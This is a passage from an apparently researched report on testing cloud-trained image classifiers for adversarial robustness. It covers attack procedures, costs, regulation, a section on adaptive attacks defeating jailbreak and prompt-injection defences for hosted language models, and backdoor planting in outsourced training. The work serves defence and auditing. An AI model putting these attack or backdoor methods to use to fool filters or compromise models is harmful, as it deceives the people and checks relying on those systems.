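can alter the final answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the certified radius R is 0.32.

The worst case for the defender is a flat decision boundary. If 90 per cent of the noisy copies fall on the correct side, the photograph is 1.28 standard deviations of the noise from that boundary, so the attacker has to move it that far to tie the vote. Cohen and colleagues showed that a boundary of any other shape would be at least as hard to cross.

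An ordinary classifier performs badly on such noisy images, because σ = 0.25 is about 64 steps on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255. Denoised smoothing solves this by cleaning each noisy copy with a separate denoising network before sending it to the classifier. The proof still holds because it applies to the denoiser and the classifier as a single model. A customer can therefore add this defence in front of an endpoint without retraining the classifier or seeing its parameters. But if the denoiser removes details the classifier needs, both accuracy and the certified radius fall.

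The defence is also expensive. Nobody knows p exactly, so the defender has to estimate a lower limit from the votes. If all 100 copies get the same label, the defender can be 99.9 per cent confident that p is at least 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.375. At $1 to $3 per thousand queries, those 100 predictions cost 10 to 30 cents per photograph, and a hostile seller could increase the marketplace's bill by uploading repeatedly.

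No adaptive attack can succeed within the certified radius unless the estimate of p is wrong, which is unlikely. But the radius is small for a photograph of ordinary size. A Euclidean radius of 0.32 allows an attacker to change one colour value by 82 steps, or about 6,700 of the 150,528 values by one step each. The usual max-norm budget of 8/255 allows changes up to about 38 times as large in Euclidean distance. Outside the radius, attackers can average their gradients over the noise, as they would with any random transformation. A seller who only crops the photograph will normally move it far outside the radius.

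## Why models are deployed untested, and who is responsible

Customers can choose sensibly among safeguards only if they know how easily an attacker could fool their model. Training services don't normally tell them, few practitioners test this, and for most models neither contracts nor laws clearly make anyone responsible for testing.

### What services report after training

The main image services report precision and recall. For the label "weapon", precision is the share of photographs the model labels as weapons that do show one, and recall is the share of weapon photographs that the model finds. Services for tabular data add measures such as a confusion matrix, which counts how often the model mistakes each class for another. All these figures come from ordinary test data.

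Amazon and Microsoft have also offered tools that go further. SageMaker Clarify compares a model's predictions for different groups of people and estimates how much each column contributed to a prediction. SageMaker Model Monitor warns customers when incoming data drifts away from the training data. Microsoft built a dashboard for Azure Machine Learning that covers fairness and explanations. New customers can no longer get Amazon's two tools. None of these tools includes accuracy under attack in its standard reports. Drift monitoring is no substitute, because it compares statistics over many inputs, which a few altered photographs barely change.

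The safety checks that Microsoft and OpenAI run on fine-tuned language models do not look for wrong labels either.

### How many practitioners test for attacks

Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers about models they had built for companies. Only one had tested a model for adversarial weaknesses before release, and none monitored a model for attacks. The researchers recruited participants through the freelancing site Upwork, so one in 21 is not a reliable estimate for the whole industry.

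Most participants tested their models for things other than adversarial robustness. They calculated precision, recall and similar scores, or tried odd inputs such as negative numbers and complex sentences. One offered colleagues a treat if they could break the model. People who try odd inputs by hand may find some weaknesses, but they are unlikely to find the small, coordinated changes that a gradient attack produces.

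The interviews suggest several reasons for the lack of testing. Clients and managers, who often set a project's requirements, rarely knew about adversarial examples. Only one participant, a defence contractor, recalled a task that took such attacks into account. Security teams and machine-learning teams worked apart, and it was often unclear who should defend the model. Several participants first heard of the problem in the interview, even though they build models for a living. A retailer that uses an automatic service because it has no machine-learning staff is even less likely to test.

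Other practitioners know about the attacks but consider them irrelevant. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners to explain their views on attacks that alter a model's input. Among those who saw little relevance, 11 said that an attacker could not access the data, 10 pointed to their particular application and seven doubted that anyone would bother to attack. Five seemed to confuse the attack with tampering with training data. Participants who knew more about machine-learning security tended to be more concerned.

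*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Comissoneru, Swann and Xia, 2020) reported, from interviews with 28 organisations, that practitioners already lacked the tools to protect their models or to detect and respond to attacks.

The share of organisations that assess the security of their AI tools rose from 37 per cent in the World Economic Forum's 2025 survey to 64 per cent in its 2026 survey. AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences* reports that the 2026 survey had 804 respondents from 92 countries, including executives, academics and public-sector security leaders. The survey question covers AI security in general, so an organisation that checks only how a supplier stores its data could count as assessing security.

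Tests may also come too late to change much. *Organization Matters* (2025) is an interview study of generative AI red teaming, in which testers imitate attackers. Eleven participants described red teaming that began after the software was built, and four described red teaming that began just before release. Fixing a problem at that stage can mean repeating expensive work.

Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference. Concern about attacks was associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning. The contrast is weak for education (p = 0.035 for security and 0.056 for machine learning, on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold). It is clearer for work experience (0.017 and 0.101), but 12 people are too few to confirm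 it. About two thirds of participants thought that security measures would mainly affect a model's accuracy, a reasonable concern because adversarial training reduces it.

None of these newer studies measured how many organisations test for adversarial examples, so the interviews by Mink and colleagues are still the most direct evidence.

### The case against robust models

Leaving a model undefended can be a sensible choice. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023, revised 2025) argues that most companies should not build robust models, because attacks are unlikely or cheaper safeguards exist outside the model.

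They compare the expected cost of errors for an ordinary model and a robust one. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of all inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs cₙ, and an error caused by an attack costs cₐ. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model handles attacks as well as any other input. The expected costs per prediction are

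ordinary: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp

robust: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

If an error on an ordinary input costs the same as an error caused by an attack, the robust model is cheaper only when its loss of accuracy, z, is less than A × p, where A is the standard model's accuracy and p is the share of inputs that are attacks. If the standard model is 95 per cent accurate and 1 per cent of inputs are attacks, z must be below 0.95 points. The robust model would therefore need an accuracy above 94.05 per cent, before counting the extra cost of training it.

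Real robust models do not stop every attack, which strengthens the argument. If a robust model correctly classifies a share r of attacked inputs, it is cheaper only when

cₐ · p · r > cₙ · (1 − p) · z

On ImageNet, a robust model is the better choice only if more than about 12 per cent of inputs are attacks. This estimate uses the best robust accuracy (62.1 per cent) and the average loss of ordinary accuracy (8.5 points), and assumes that errors on attacked and ordinary inputs are equally harmful.

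Raff and colleagues overstate how much computing it takes to train a robust model, at least for fine-tuning. They put the extra computing at 100 to more than 1,000 times the usual amount, but adversarial fine-tuning of Swin took only 6 to 17 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

They then rate how realistic each kind of attack is, based on their own judgement rather than measured rates. They consider altered inputs a realistic threat when the attacker has black-box or grey-box access. They call white-box attacks impractical for most companies, since anyone with that much access could probably do harm more easily in another way. For instance, someone able to alter a hospital's scans undetected could change the diagnosis in the patient's record instead.

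Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, also argue that researchers overestimate what attackers know and can do. One published attack was meant to fool a system that flags suspicious access to hospital records. Even with partial knowledge, the attacker would have to know of 24,749 access requests from a single week, whereas a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe about 140. Eykholt and colleagues add that attackers usually have to probe a model first, which looks unlike normal use and gives the defender a chance to stop them. An attack made entirely on a public backbone needs no probing, so this second point does not apply to it.

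The safeguards Raff and colleagues recommend are mostly ordinary business controls. A company can require a credit card or a security key before anyone may use the model, add hand-written rules, or retrain regularly so that old attacks stop working. It can also have staff carefully check a random sample of predictions for wrong labels, which doesn't require them to recognise an attack. If they check 3,000 and find no errors, the company can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one prediction in 1,000 is a successful attack.

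### How common attacks are

Few attacks are known. In the survey of 139 practitioners by Grosse and colleagues, 24 said that someone had circumvented one of their AI systems, but only three described altered inputs. One case involved job applicants gaming a recruitment system. The other two involved errors in self-driving vehicles, which the participants doubted anyone had caused on purpose. Another participant had seen users try different comments to learn what triggered spam and abuse filters, then share the results. Sellers could probe the marketplace's weapon filter in much the same way.

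Low counts are weak evidence of safety, however, because a company that does not monitor for attacks will miss most of them.

Opportunities for attack are much more common. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 practitioners between April and July 2023. Outsiders had the access needed for a black-box attack in 34.6 per cent of cases and for a white-box attack in 4.1 per cent. About a quarter of participants gave outsiders no access to the data, the model or its outputs.

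Limits on queries would stop some of these attacks. Most of the published black-box attacks that Grosse and colleagues considered needed 100 to 1,000 queries. In the survey, 15.6 per cent of participants allowed fewer than 100 queries and 15.5 per cent allowed unlimited queries. But 48.1 per cent fine-tuned models from third parties, and an attacker can sometimes prepare examples on the original model without querying the fine-tuned one.

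### A photo sorter and a fraud filter

A company that sorts only its own staff's photographs has almost no reason to pay for robustness. Nobody outside the company can submit an input, so p is close to zero. Raff and colleagues similarly distinguish internal models from fraud-detection models, which deal with people who may be hostile.

The marketplace's photo sorter is a harder case. Suppose one photograph in 1,000 is an attack and the ImageNet figures above apply. A robust model is worthwhile only if a missed weapon costs at least 137 times as much as an ordinary filing error. That is plausible if a missed weapon can lead to a fine or an injury. But the marketplace can have staff check new sellers' first listings and let buyers report knives. If these measures prevent nine tenths of the harm from missed weapons, the required ratio rises to nearly 1,400.

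A fraud filter is more likely to need a robust model. Suppose a missed fraud costs a bank $500, a wrongly blocked payment costs $5, and a robust filter is two points less accurate but withstands half of all attacks. Before training costs, the robust filter pays off once more than about one payment in 2,500 is an attack. Only frauds altered to get past the filter count as attacks here, but criminals have a strong incentive to keep trying. The bank might still do better by asking for a second proof of identity before large payments.

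Other safeguards can matter more than a robust model, even when an attack succeeds on a large scale. Criminals in China used stolen photographs and faked video to get past a government facial-recognition system, and obtained $77 million through fraudulent invoices. Raff and colleagues argue that fingerprints or in-person registration would have been a better defence than a robust model. In another case, researchers fooled Cylance, an antivirus product, by adding harmless-looking text to malicious files. Raff and colleagues conclude that a robust model was one of the few workable defences there, because anyone could obtain the product and take it apart. The same reasoning applies when a customer exports a model into a phone app.

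### Why low risk still requires an assessment

These calculations depend on numbers that a customer does not have at the start. Checking a sample of predictions can narrow the plausible range of p, and the business can estimate the two costs. But measuring z and r requires testing both an ordinary and a robust model. A customer also needs to know how many attacks fool the ordinary model, because the calculation assumes that all of them do. If only half did, a robust model would provide less benefit.

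The value of p can also change after deployment. A seller who finds a method that works may share it, so a month without attacks is only weak evidence that the next will be the same. Raff and colleagues accept that attackers will eventually turn to adversarial examples if companies improve only their other defences, and they recommend that companies include robustness in their long-term plans.

They recommend that some organisations carry out a formal risk assessment now, then use more robust models where the risk is highest. These organisations include banks, governments and their suppliers, and commercially successful companies whose models other businesses build on. The large training services seem to belong to the last group. Each customer may face too little risk to justify its own research on robustness, but a provider could spread the cost over thousands of customers.

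### Contracts, laws and audit catalogues

Cloud contracts usually divide responsibility for security between the provider and the customer. Under AWS's shared responsibility model, Amazon handles "security of the cloud", meaning its buildings, machines and networks, while customers handle "security in the cloud", which includes their data and who may access it. Google and Microsoft divide responsibility similarly.

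Adversarial examples do not fit this division well. A seller can fool the weapon filter without breaking into anything, and the weakness is in a model that the provider's code selected and trained. Unless the provider has promised some level of robustness, the customer will probably bear the loss.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The Act does not set a minimum robust accuracy.

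The Act defines a "provider" as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A customer of a training service will often be the provider and carry the main duties. Article 25 requires that customer and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the customer needs to comply. A lender could use this to ask a training service for test results or access to run its own tests.

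Most customers, however, do not build high-risk systems. The Act's high-risk list does not include sorting product photographs. It does include scoring individuals' creditworthiness, but that entry exempts systems for detecting financial fraud. The Act therefore does not require a typical fraud filter to be robust, even though robustness may matter more for a fraud filter than for most models.

The Act takes effect in stages. Duties for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and developers of the most capable models must carry out adversarial testing. This does not guarantee that each customer's fine-tuned version is tested. Under the original text, duties for most high-risk systems, including credit scoring, were to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI built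 into regulated products. Customers can check the current consolidated text to see which date applies to them.

In 2021, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security published AIC4, a catalogue of audit criteria for AI cloud services. A provider that wants a favourable audit report has to assess threats to its models, test their robustness and add countermeasures where needed. The catalogue is voluntary. Customers can ask for the auditor's report, and should check whether the audit covered the models they train or only the provider's own.

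The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) updated its guide to adversarial machine learning in 2025. The guide defines the main attacks and describes the limits of known defences, but it imposes no duties. NIST's separate AI Risk Management Framework, which is also voluntary, recommends that organisations evaluate and document the security of their AI systems, including risks from suppliers.

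| Document | Binding? | Training service | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, once the duties apply | Agree in writing to give necessary information and help | Usually responsible for the system's robustness |
| AIC4 | No | Test models and address risks to pass the audit | No duties; can ask for the report |
| NIST guidance | No | Can use it to plan tests and defences | Can use it to assess risks and question suppliers |

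### Whether disclosure helps attackers more than customers

Providers could object that publishing robustness results would help attackers. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) measured one version of this risk by testing nine transfer attacks using 181 image models, some ordinary and some defended, for example by adversarial training. Attackers generally did best when their surrogate model and the target were both defended or both undefended, so knowing whether a model is defended helps them.

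These are the target models' average error rates on ImageNet under one of the attacks, VNI-FGSM, with ε = 4/255:

| Attacker's surrogate | Ordinary target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.2% | 30.0% |
| Defended | 34.8% | 36.4% |

If a provider announces that its model is defended, the attacker uses a defended surrogate and the error rate is 36.4 per cent. If the provider keeps secret whether its model is defended, its best strategy is to choose at random, using an ordinary model 21.5 per cent of the time. The attacker then has to guess which surrogate to use, and the expected error rate is 36.1 per cent, about a third of a percentage point lower.

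Across the nine attacks and two datasets, disclosure increased errors in 11 of 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. When the attacker could choose the best attack, the increase was 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10. These figures support Fenaux and colleagues' conclusion that transparency can conflict with security, but they suggest that the conflict is minor. The benefit of secrecy also depends on sometimes deploying an undefended model, which few customers would accept.

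The potential benefit of disclosure to customers far exceeds the harm. In the table, an attacker who knows what kind of model they face causes errors on 58.2 per cent of images if the model is ordinary and 36.4 per cent if it is defended. A customer who learns that a model is undefended can choose another or add safeguards, potentially reducing errors under attack by about 22 percentage points.

The study covers only whether a model is defended. Naming the backbone and its frozen layers could help attackers far more, because they can prepare attacks on a public copy of the backbone. But a backbone is hard to keep secret when an attacker can identify it from the model's scores or sign up as a customer. A provider could keep those details private and still tell each customer the model's robust accuracy, along with the norm, budget and attack used to measure it.

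## How to test a model trained by a service

A customer can test how easily attackers could fool its model without involving the provider, because some attack software works through a prediction endpoint. An outside auditor can run the same test with the customer's account. The test will usually make the model look more robust than it is, since an endpoint does not give the gradients that the strongest attacks need. If the service lets the customer export the model, the test becomes stronger and cheaper.

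### A procedure for customers and auditors

1. State the attacker's goal, access and perturbation budget. The marketplace might assume a seller who wants a weapon to avoid the label "weapon", can guess which public backbone the service uses, and may change each colour value by up to 8/255.
2. Choose about 1,000 inputs of the kind this attacker would start from, here photographs of weapons, and keep them out of the training data.
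3. Send them unaltered. Any that the model gets wrong already count as failures.
4. Send rotated, cropped, blurred and recompressed copies.
5. Fine-tune several likely backbones on the marketplace's own photographs, make adversarial examples on these surrogates, and send them to the endpoint.
6. Run a query attack on the photographs that the transfer attacks did not turn into errors.
7. If the service allows export, run gradient attacks on the exported model and send the results to the endpoint too.
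8. Have someone check that the successful examples still show weapons.
9. Repeat the test whenever the service retrains the model.

A model counts as robust on a photograph only if every attack within the perturbation budget fails. Rotated and blurred copies exceed that budget, so they need a separate score.

These realistic changes are the easiest part of the test. Goodman and colleagues tried them on InceptionV3, using ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. Noise lowered the network's accuracy from 77 to 52 per cent, simulated snow to 40, rotation to 30 and blur to 20, although people could still recognise the objects. The results depend on the strength of each change. Rotation did the most damage at around 135 degrees, but few sellers would list a product photograph at that angle.

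In transfer attacks, the customer has an advantage over most attackers because it owns the training photographs. Goodman and colleagues attacked providers' ready-made services without that advantage. They took a public ResNet-152 and trained only its last layer to distinguish cats from other animals. Their attack changed this surrogate's label for a photograph and pushed its later-layer features away from those of the original. They report success rates above 90 per cent on 100 photographs of cats. Examples made to fool several public networks at once worked less than half the time on Amazon's, Google's and Clarifai's services, and the researchers suggest that the services weakened them by resizing and cropping. A tester should therefore try several surrogates and apply random resizing and cropping while making the examples.

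For the query attack, the tester can use Square Attack if the endpoint returns scores and HopSkipJump if it returns only labels.

A retrained model needs to be tested with new adversarial examples as well as old ones, because an attacker can make new ones, as Papernot and colleagues did against Google's retrained model.

A hosted model can also change without the customer retraining it. Zhou and colleagues describe a 2024 audit of commercial endpoints for Llama language models, in which 11 of 31 gave outputs that differed statistically from those of the published weights. The marketplace can check for such changes by resending a fixed set of photographs every month and comparing the scores with those saved earlier.

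### How AutoAttack combines four attacks

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack because researchers kept overestimating their own defences. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, so the tester has nothing to tune:

- APGD-CE is projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step and restarts from the best point so far.
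- APGD-T works the same way but uses a different loss and aims at nine wrong labels in turn.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and succeeds if that change is within the budget.
- Square Attack makes its random changes in square patches and sends up to 5,000 queries per image. It needs scores but no gradients.

The second loss is there because the usual one can fail. Write z for the scores that a model turns into probabilities p. The gradient of the usual loss for the correct label y is

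−(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ

where the sum runs over the wrong labels. Suppose a model with two labels gives the correct one a lead of 2, and a developer multiplies all its scores by 100. Every answer stays the same, but the lead is now 200 and the wrong label's probability is about 10⁻⁸⁷. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds that to zero, so the whole gradient vanishes and the attack cannot move. APGD-T instead maximises

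−(z_y − z_t) / (z₁ − ½(z₃ + z₄))

where t is the target label and z₁, z₃ and z₄ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged. The formula needs at least four labels, so a model that only separates weapons from everything else requires a different loss.

The table shows robust accuracy under each attack for four of the models that Croce and Hein tested. The perturbation budgets were about 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

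| Model | No attack | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained, CIFAR-10 | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Adversarially trained, ImageNet | 63.4% | 31.0% | 27.7% | 28.4% | 46.8% | 27.6% |
| A failed defence, CIFAR-10 | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, CIFAR-10 | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

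A tester who ran only APGD-CE would have rated the failed defence as the most robust of the four. The last column can be lower than any single attack's result because different attacks succeed on different images. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 models with non-random defences, and the difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them.

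Not every model needs all four attacks. In *Less Is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025) ran them in sequence on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, giving each attack only the images that the network still classified correctly. On one adversarially trained network, APGD-CE caused errors on 28.6 per cent of images and APGD-T raised this to 32.2 per cent. FAB and Square Attack caused no further errors but increased the average number of passes through the network from 1,440 to 6,683 per image. But on a network that relied on obscuring its gradients for defence, Square Attack raised the error rate from 75.6 to 86.5 per cent. A customer with an exported model could start with the two APGD attacks, but should still run Square Attack because the customer may not know how the provider trained the model.

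AutoAttack's result is still only an upper limit on robust accuracy, so it helps that RobustBench lists the lowest accuracy known from any attack beside it, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes.

### Warning signs of a misleading result

An attack that fails because of a bug produces the same score as one that fails because the model is robust. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, list six signs that help tell the two apart. They checked published defences on 100 images each, then repaired the attacks and remeasured robust accuracy. Some defences showed several signs, so the examples below do not isolate the effect of each repair.

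| Warning sign | Repair | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or cannot be computed | Replace the faulty part with a smooth approximation | Defensive distillation: 95% → 1% |
| Tiny random changes move the loss by 10% or more | Average the gradient over many random versions | Random input transformations: 32% → 0% |
| The attack finds an adversarial example but returns a later, failed attempt | Keep the best attempt | k-Winners-Take-All: successes discarded on 23% of images |
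| The loss is still improving in the last ten steps | Use more or larger steps | Ensemble of diverse networks, tested with ten steps: 48% → 0% |
| Examples fool the surrogate but not the target | Include every part of the defence in the attack | JPEG compression on a model with distorted scores: 74% → 1% |
| The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Use a different loss | A detector of adversarial examples: 77% → 1% |

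If an attack fails even with no limit on how much it can change the image, the attack is at fault, because an attacker could replace the photograph with one from another class. Pintor and colleagues ran this check on six published robust models. The unlimited attack failed on at least two of ten images for every model, and they call all six evaluations unreliable. These failures show that the attack can get stuck, but they don't measure how much lower the models' true robust accuracy is.

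The JPEG example shows why automatic attacks can't replace adaptive ones. The two APGD attacks left that model with 51 and 70 per cent robust accuracy because the researchers had to run them on a version without the defence. An attack that accounted for the compression and the distorted scores reduced its robust accuracy to 1 per cent.

A tester with only an endpoint cannot check gradients but can still look for signs that the attack is failing. The same attack software should reduce an ordinary public network to nearly zero robust accuracy at 8/255. On the customer's model, robust accuracy should approach zero as the perturbation budget grows. If doubling the number of queries still lowers robust accuracy noticeably, the attack had not converged. If the model can be exported and a query attack beats a gradient attack on it, the gradients are probably misleading. RobustBench flags results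 for the same reason.

### Which tools work through an endpoint

Foolbox, CleverHans, Torchattacks and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) are open-source Python libraries with ready-made attacks. They are most useful on surrogates and exported models, where the tester can compute gradients. ART can also treat an endpoint as a function that takes images and returns predictions, which is enough to run Square Attack or HopSkipJump. Square Attack is the only one of AutoAttack's four attacks that can run this way.

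Pintor and colleagues found that projected gradient descent in all four libraries returned its last attempt even if an earlier one had succeeded. Testers should check whether their version still does this. AutoAttack has a related problem in transfer tests. It returns the original photograph when it cannot fool the surrogate, and sending that photograph to the endpoint does not test the model's robustness.

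Goodman and colleagues released perceptron-benchmark, which tests local models and cloud endpoints against 15 kinds of realistic change, including rotation, blur, occlusion, fog and rain. The tool dates from 2020, so a tester may have to update its connections to current services. Recompressing photographs at several quality settings takes only a few lines of code.

Software that works through an endpoint also has to handle the endpoint's errors. According to AWS's *Running a trained Amazon Rekognition Custom Labels model*, the service returns an error when queries arrive faster than the model can process them. If the software records that error as a failed attack, the model will look more robust than it is. The tester should save altered images in a lossless format such as PNG, because JPEG compression can erase small changes before the model receives them.

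### A worked example and its cost

Suppose the marketplace tests its model on 1,000 photographs of weapons. The model recognises 950 of them unaltered. Transfer attacks turn 250 of these into errors and a query attack turns another 320, so 380 survive. The attack success rate is 570 out of 950, or 60 per cent, and robust accuracy on weapons is 38 per cent. The 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.38 × 0.62 / 1,000) = 0.030

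or 3 percentage points either way. This margin covers only the luck of which photographs the marketplace picked. It does not cover the weakness of the attacks, and a stronger attack added to the same test can only lower the 380. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 9,000 photographs and nine times as many queries.

If the query attack may send 4,000 queries per photograph, the marketplace should budget for up to 4 million. Custom Labels charges for the time a model runs rather than for each query. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition pricing* lists a rate of $4 per inference hour and gives an example in which 440,000 images take about 44 hours. At that speed, 4 million queries would take about 400 hours and cost about $1,600. The bill would probably be lower, because the attack stops when it succeeds. If the 320 successes took 900 queries each and the 380 failures took the full 4,000, the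 attack would send about 1.8 million queries and cost about $720.

Prices on other platforms are harder to compare. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform pricing* lists $1.375 an hour for hosting an automatically trained image model, so the cost of a test depends on how many images the model can process in an hour. Microsoft limits Custom Vision's standard tier to ten transactions a second, so 4 million queries would take at least 4.6 days.

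| Service | Basis for the estimate | Cost of 4 million queries |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Rekognition Custom Labels | $4 an hour, 10,000 images an hour | $1,600 |
| Google AutoML for images | $1.375 an hour, assuming Amazon's speed | $550 |
| Azure Custom Vision | $1 to $3 per thousand, as Yu and colleagues paid for *CloudLeak* | $4,000 to $12,000 |
| Amazon's ready-made image labelling | $1 per thousand for the first million, then $0.80 | $3,400 |

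Testing can easily cost more than training. AWS charges $1 per training hour for Custom Labels and says that 90 per cent of models train in less than 24 hours, so most cost under $24 to train. A customer who retrains every week could run the full test only after major changes and a smaller one in between. With 100 photographs, the query attack would cost at most $160, but the margin of error would be nearly ten percentage points. Sending 1,000 photographs, each altered in 15 realistic ways at four strengths, would cost about $24.

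Customers should stop the model after the test, because Custom Labels charges for every hour it runs, even if it receives no images.

### Terms that may restrict testing

Microsoft lets Azure customers test their own environments but prohibits "automated testing that generates excessive traffic". A query attack that stays within a service's published rate limit is easier to justify than one that triggers thousands of errors, but a customer planning millions of queries should ask the provider first.

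AWS's *Penetration Testing* allows security tests on only certain services. An undated answer in AWS re:Post's *Penetration testing for Amazon API Gateway and AWS Lambda functions* lists those services without Rekognition or SageMaker, though the list may have changed since. Omission from the list can matter, since AWS does not support customers' penetration tests of Connect Customer, which is also not listed.

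It is unclear whether these rules cover adversarial examples. Penetration testing usually means trying to break into a system, whereas a query attack on one's own model consists of ordinary prediction requests. A customer can resolve this by getting the provider's written permission for a stated number of queries, query rate and dates. An outside auditor also needs the customer's permission.

### What endpoint access, weights and training records add

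| Access | What the tester can do | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | Try realistic changes, transfer attacks and query attacks | How much further gradient attacks would lower the score |
| Exported weights | Run AutoAttack, design adaptive attacks and check the gradients | Whether the hosted model behaves like the exported one |
| Training records | Build closer surrogates and remove test inputs that the service trained on | Robust accuracy, unless the tester also runs attacks |

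Croce and Hein's results show roughly how much a tester misses without weights. On the adversarially trained ImageNet model, robust accuracy was 46.8 per cent under Square Attack alone and 27.6 per cent under all four attacks. On the CIFAR-10 model, the gap was nine points. Good transfer attacks could close part of the gap.

A tester who exports the model's weights can run as many attacks as their own computer allows without paying for queries. But the exported model may be a compressed version of the hosted one. When Hong and colleagues attacked the on-device version of a Google AutoML model, few of the adversarial examples worked on the hosted model. A tester should report separate scores for the two versions and should not treat a low transfer rate as proof that the hosted model is robust.

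Training records are most useful for planning attacks. The tester can use the name of the backbone and the list of frozen layers to decide which surrogate to build, and can include the recorded resizing, cropping and compression steps in the attack. If the provider used adversarial training, the records should include the norm and budget, so the tester can also try perturbations that use a different norm or exceed the budget. A customer who cannot get the full records could ask for only these facts, which reveal little about other customers' data.

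### Few language-model defences have had full adaptive tests

Providers and security companies also sell filters and other defences for hosted models, and customers may need to test these themselves rather than rely on the sellers' tests. Zhou and colleagues, who searched for work up to June 2026, reviewed 120 studies of hosted language models, including 50 defences. Only five of 20 defences in one category had undergone a full adaptive evaluation, while seven had undergone a partial one and eight none.

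That category is behavioural integrity, meaning whether a model follows its provider's policies and prioritises instructions correctly. Nearly all 20 defences target jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, or prompt injection, where a model follows instructions hidden in a document or web page. Only one protects against harmful fine-tuning. The review did not count earlier work on hosted classifiers, so "five in 20" does not apply to defences for image or tabular models. The review also covers only a sample of the research on behavioural integrity. Its two reviewers agreed less often about adaptive testing than about any other question they compared.

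In two studies that the review cites, adaptive attacks bypassed every defence tested. In one, they succeeded more than 50 per cent of the time against each of eight prompt-injection defences. In the other, which tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, they succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most, although the original evaluations of most of the defences had reported rates near zero.

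Researchers also often test defences under conditions that differ from those customers face. Only 15 of the 50 defences had been tried on a production service, compared with 45 of the 70 attack and measurement studies. Zhou and colleagues recommend giving the attacker full knowledge of the defence and reporting how much computing and how many queries the attack used. A customer can ask a seller for these details, then repeat the test on its own fine-tuned model with the filter switched on.

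## What testing cannot show if the trainer is not trusted

The tests described so far look for accidental weaknesses. A dishonest provider, or an intruder in its training system, could also plant a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that the attacker triggers by changing the input in a chosen way. For instance, a corrupt employee of the provider could alter sellers' knife photographs for a fee so that the marketplace's model classifies them as toys.

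### A sticker on a stop sign

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) studies outsourced training. A customer sends a network design and training data to a trainer, who returns the trained parameters. The customer accepts the model if it is accurate enough on photographs the trainer has never seen.

In an experiment, the researchers acted as the dishonest trainer. They pasted a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, onto photographs of stop signs and labelled these as speed-limit signs. The resulting detector was 89.3 per cent accurate on ordinary photographs, compared with 90 per cent for an honestly trained one, so it would probably have passed the customer's check. But when stop signs had the square on them, it classified more than 90 per cent of them as speed-limit signs.

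The backdoor also survived fine-tuning. The researchers strengthened the neurons that responded to the square, then retrained the network's last layers on clean photographs of Swedish signs. The new model was 71.3 per cent accurate on ordinary signs but less than 49 per cent on signs with the square. A provider that unknowingly starts from a backdoored backbone could therefore pass the backdoor on to its customers.

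Gu and colleagues planted this backdoor through mislabelled training examples, which limits how well an attacker can hide it. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that a defender can reconstruct the trigger rule of such a backdoor from the model's weights and as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used. The defender can run the attacker's own training procedure, which taught the rule to a model from that many examples. The proof does not cover attackers who set the weights directly or choose the random numbers used in training, and a training service can do both.

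### A signature hidden in a classifier

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a trainer can give any classifier a backdoor that no efficient test using queries can detect. They used digital signatures, which software companies also use to prove that an update is genuine. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with only the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce a valid one.

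The backdoor works as follows:

1. The trainer generates the two keys and trains an honest classifier.
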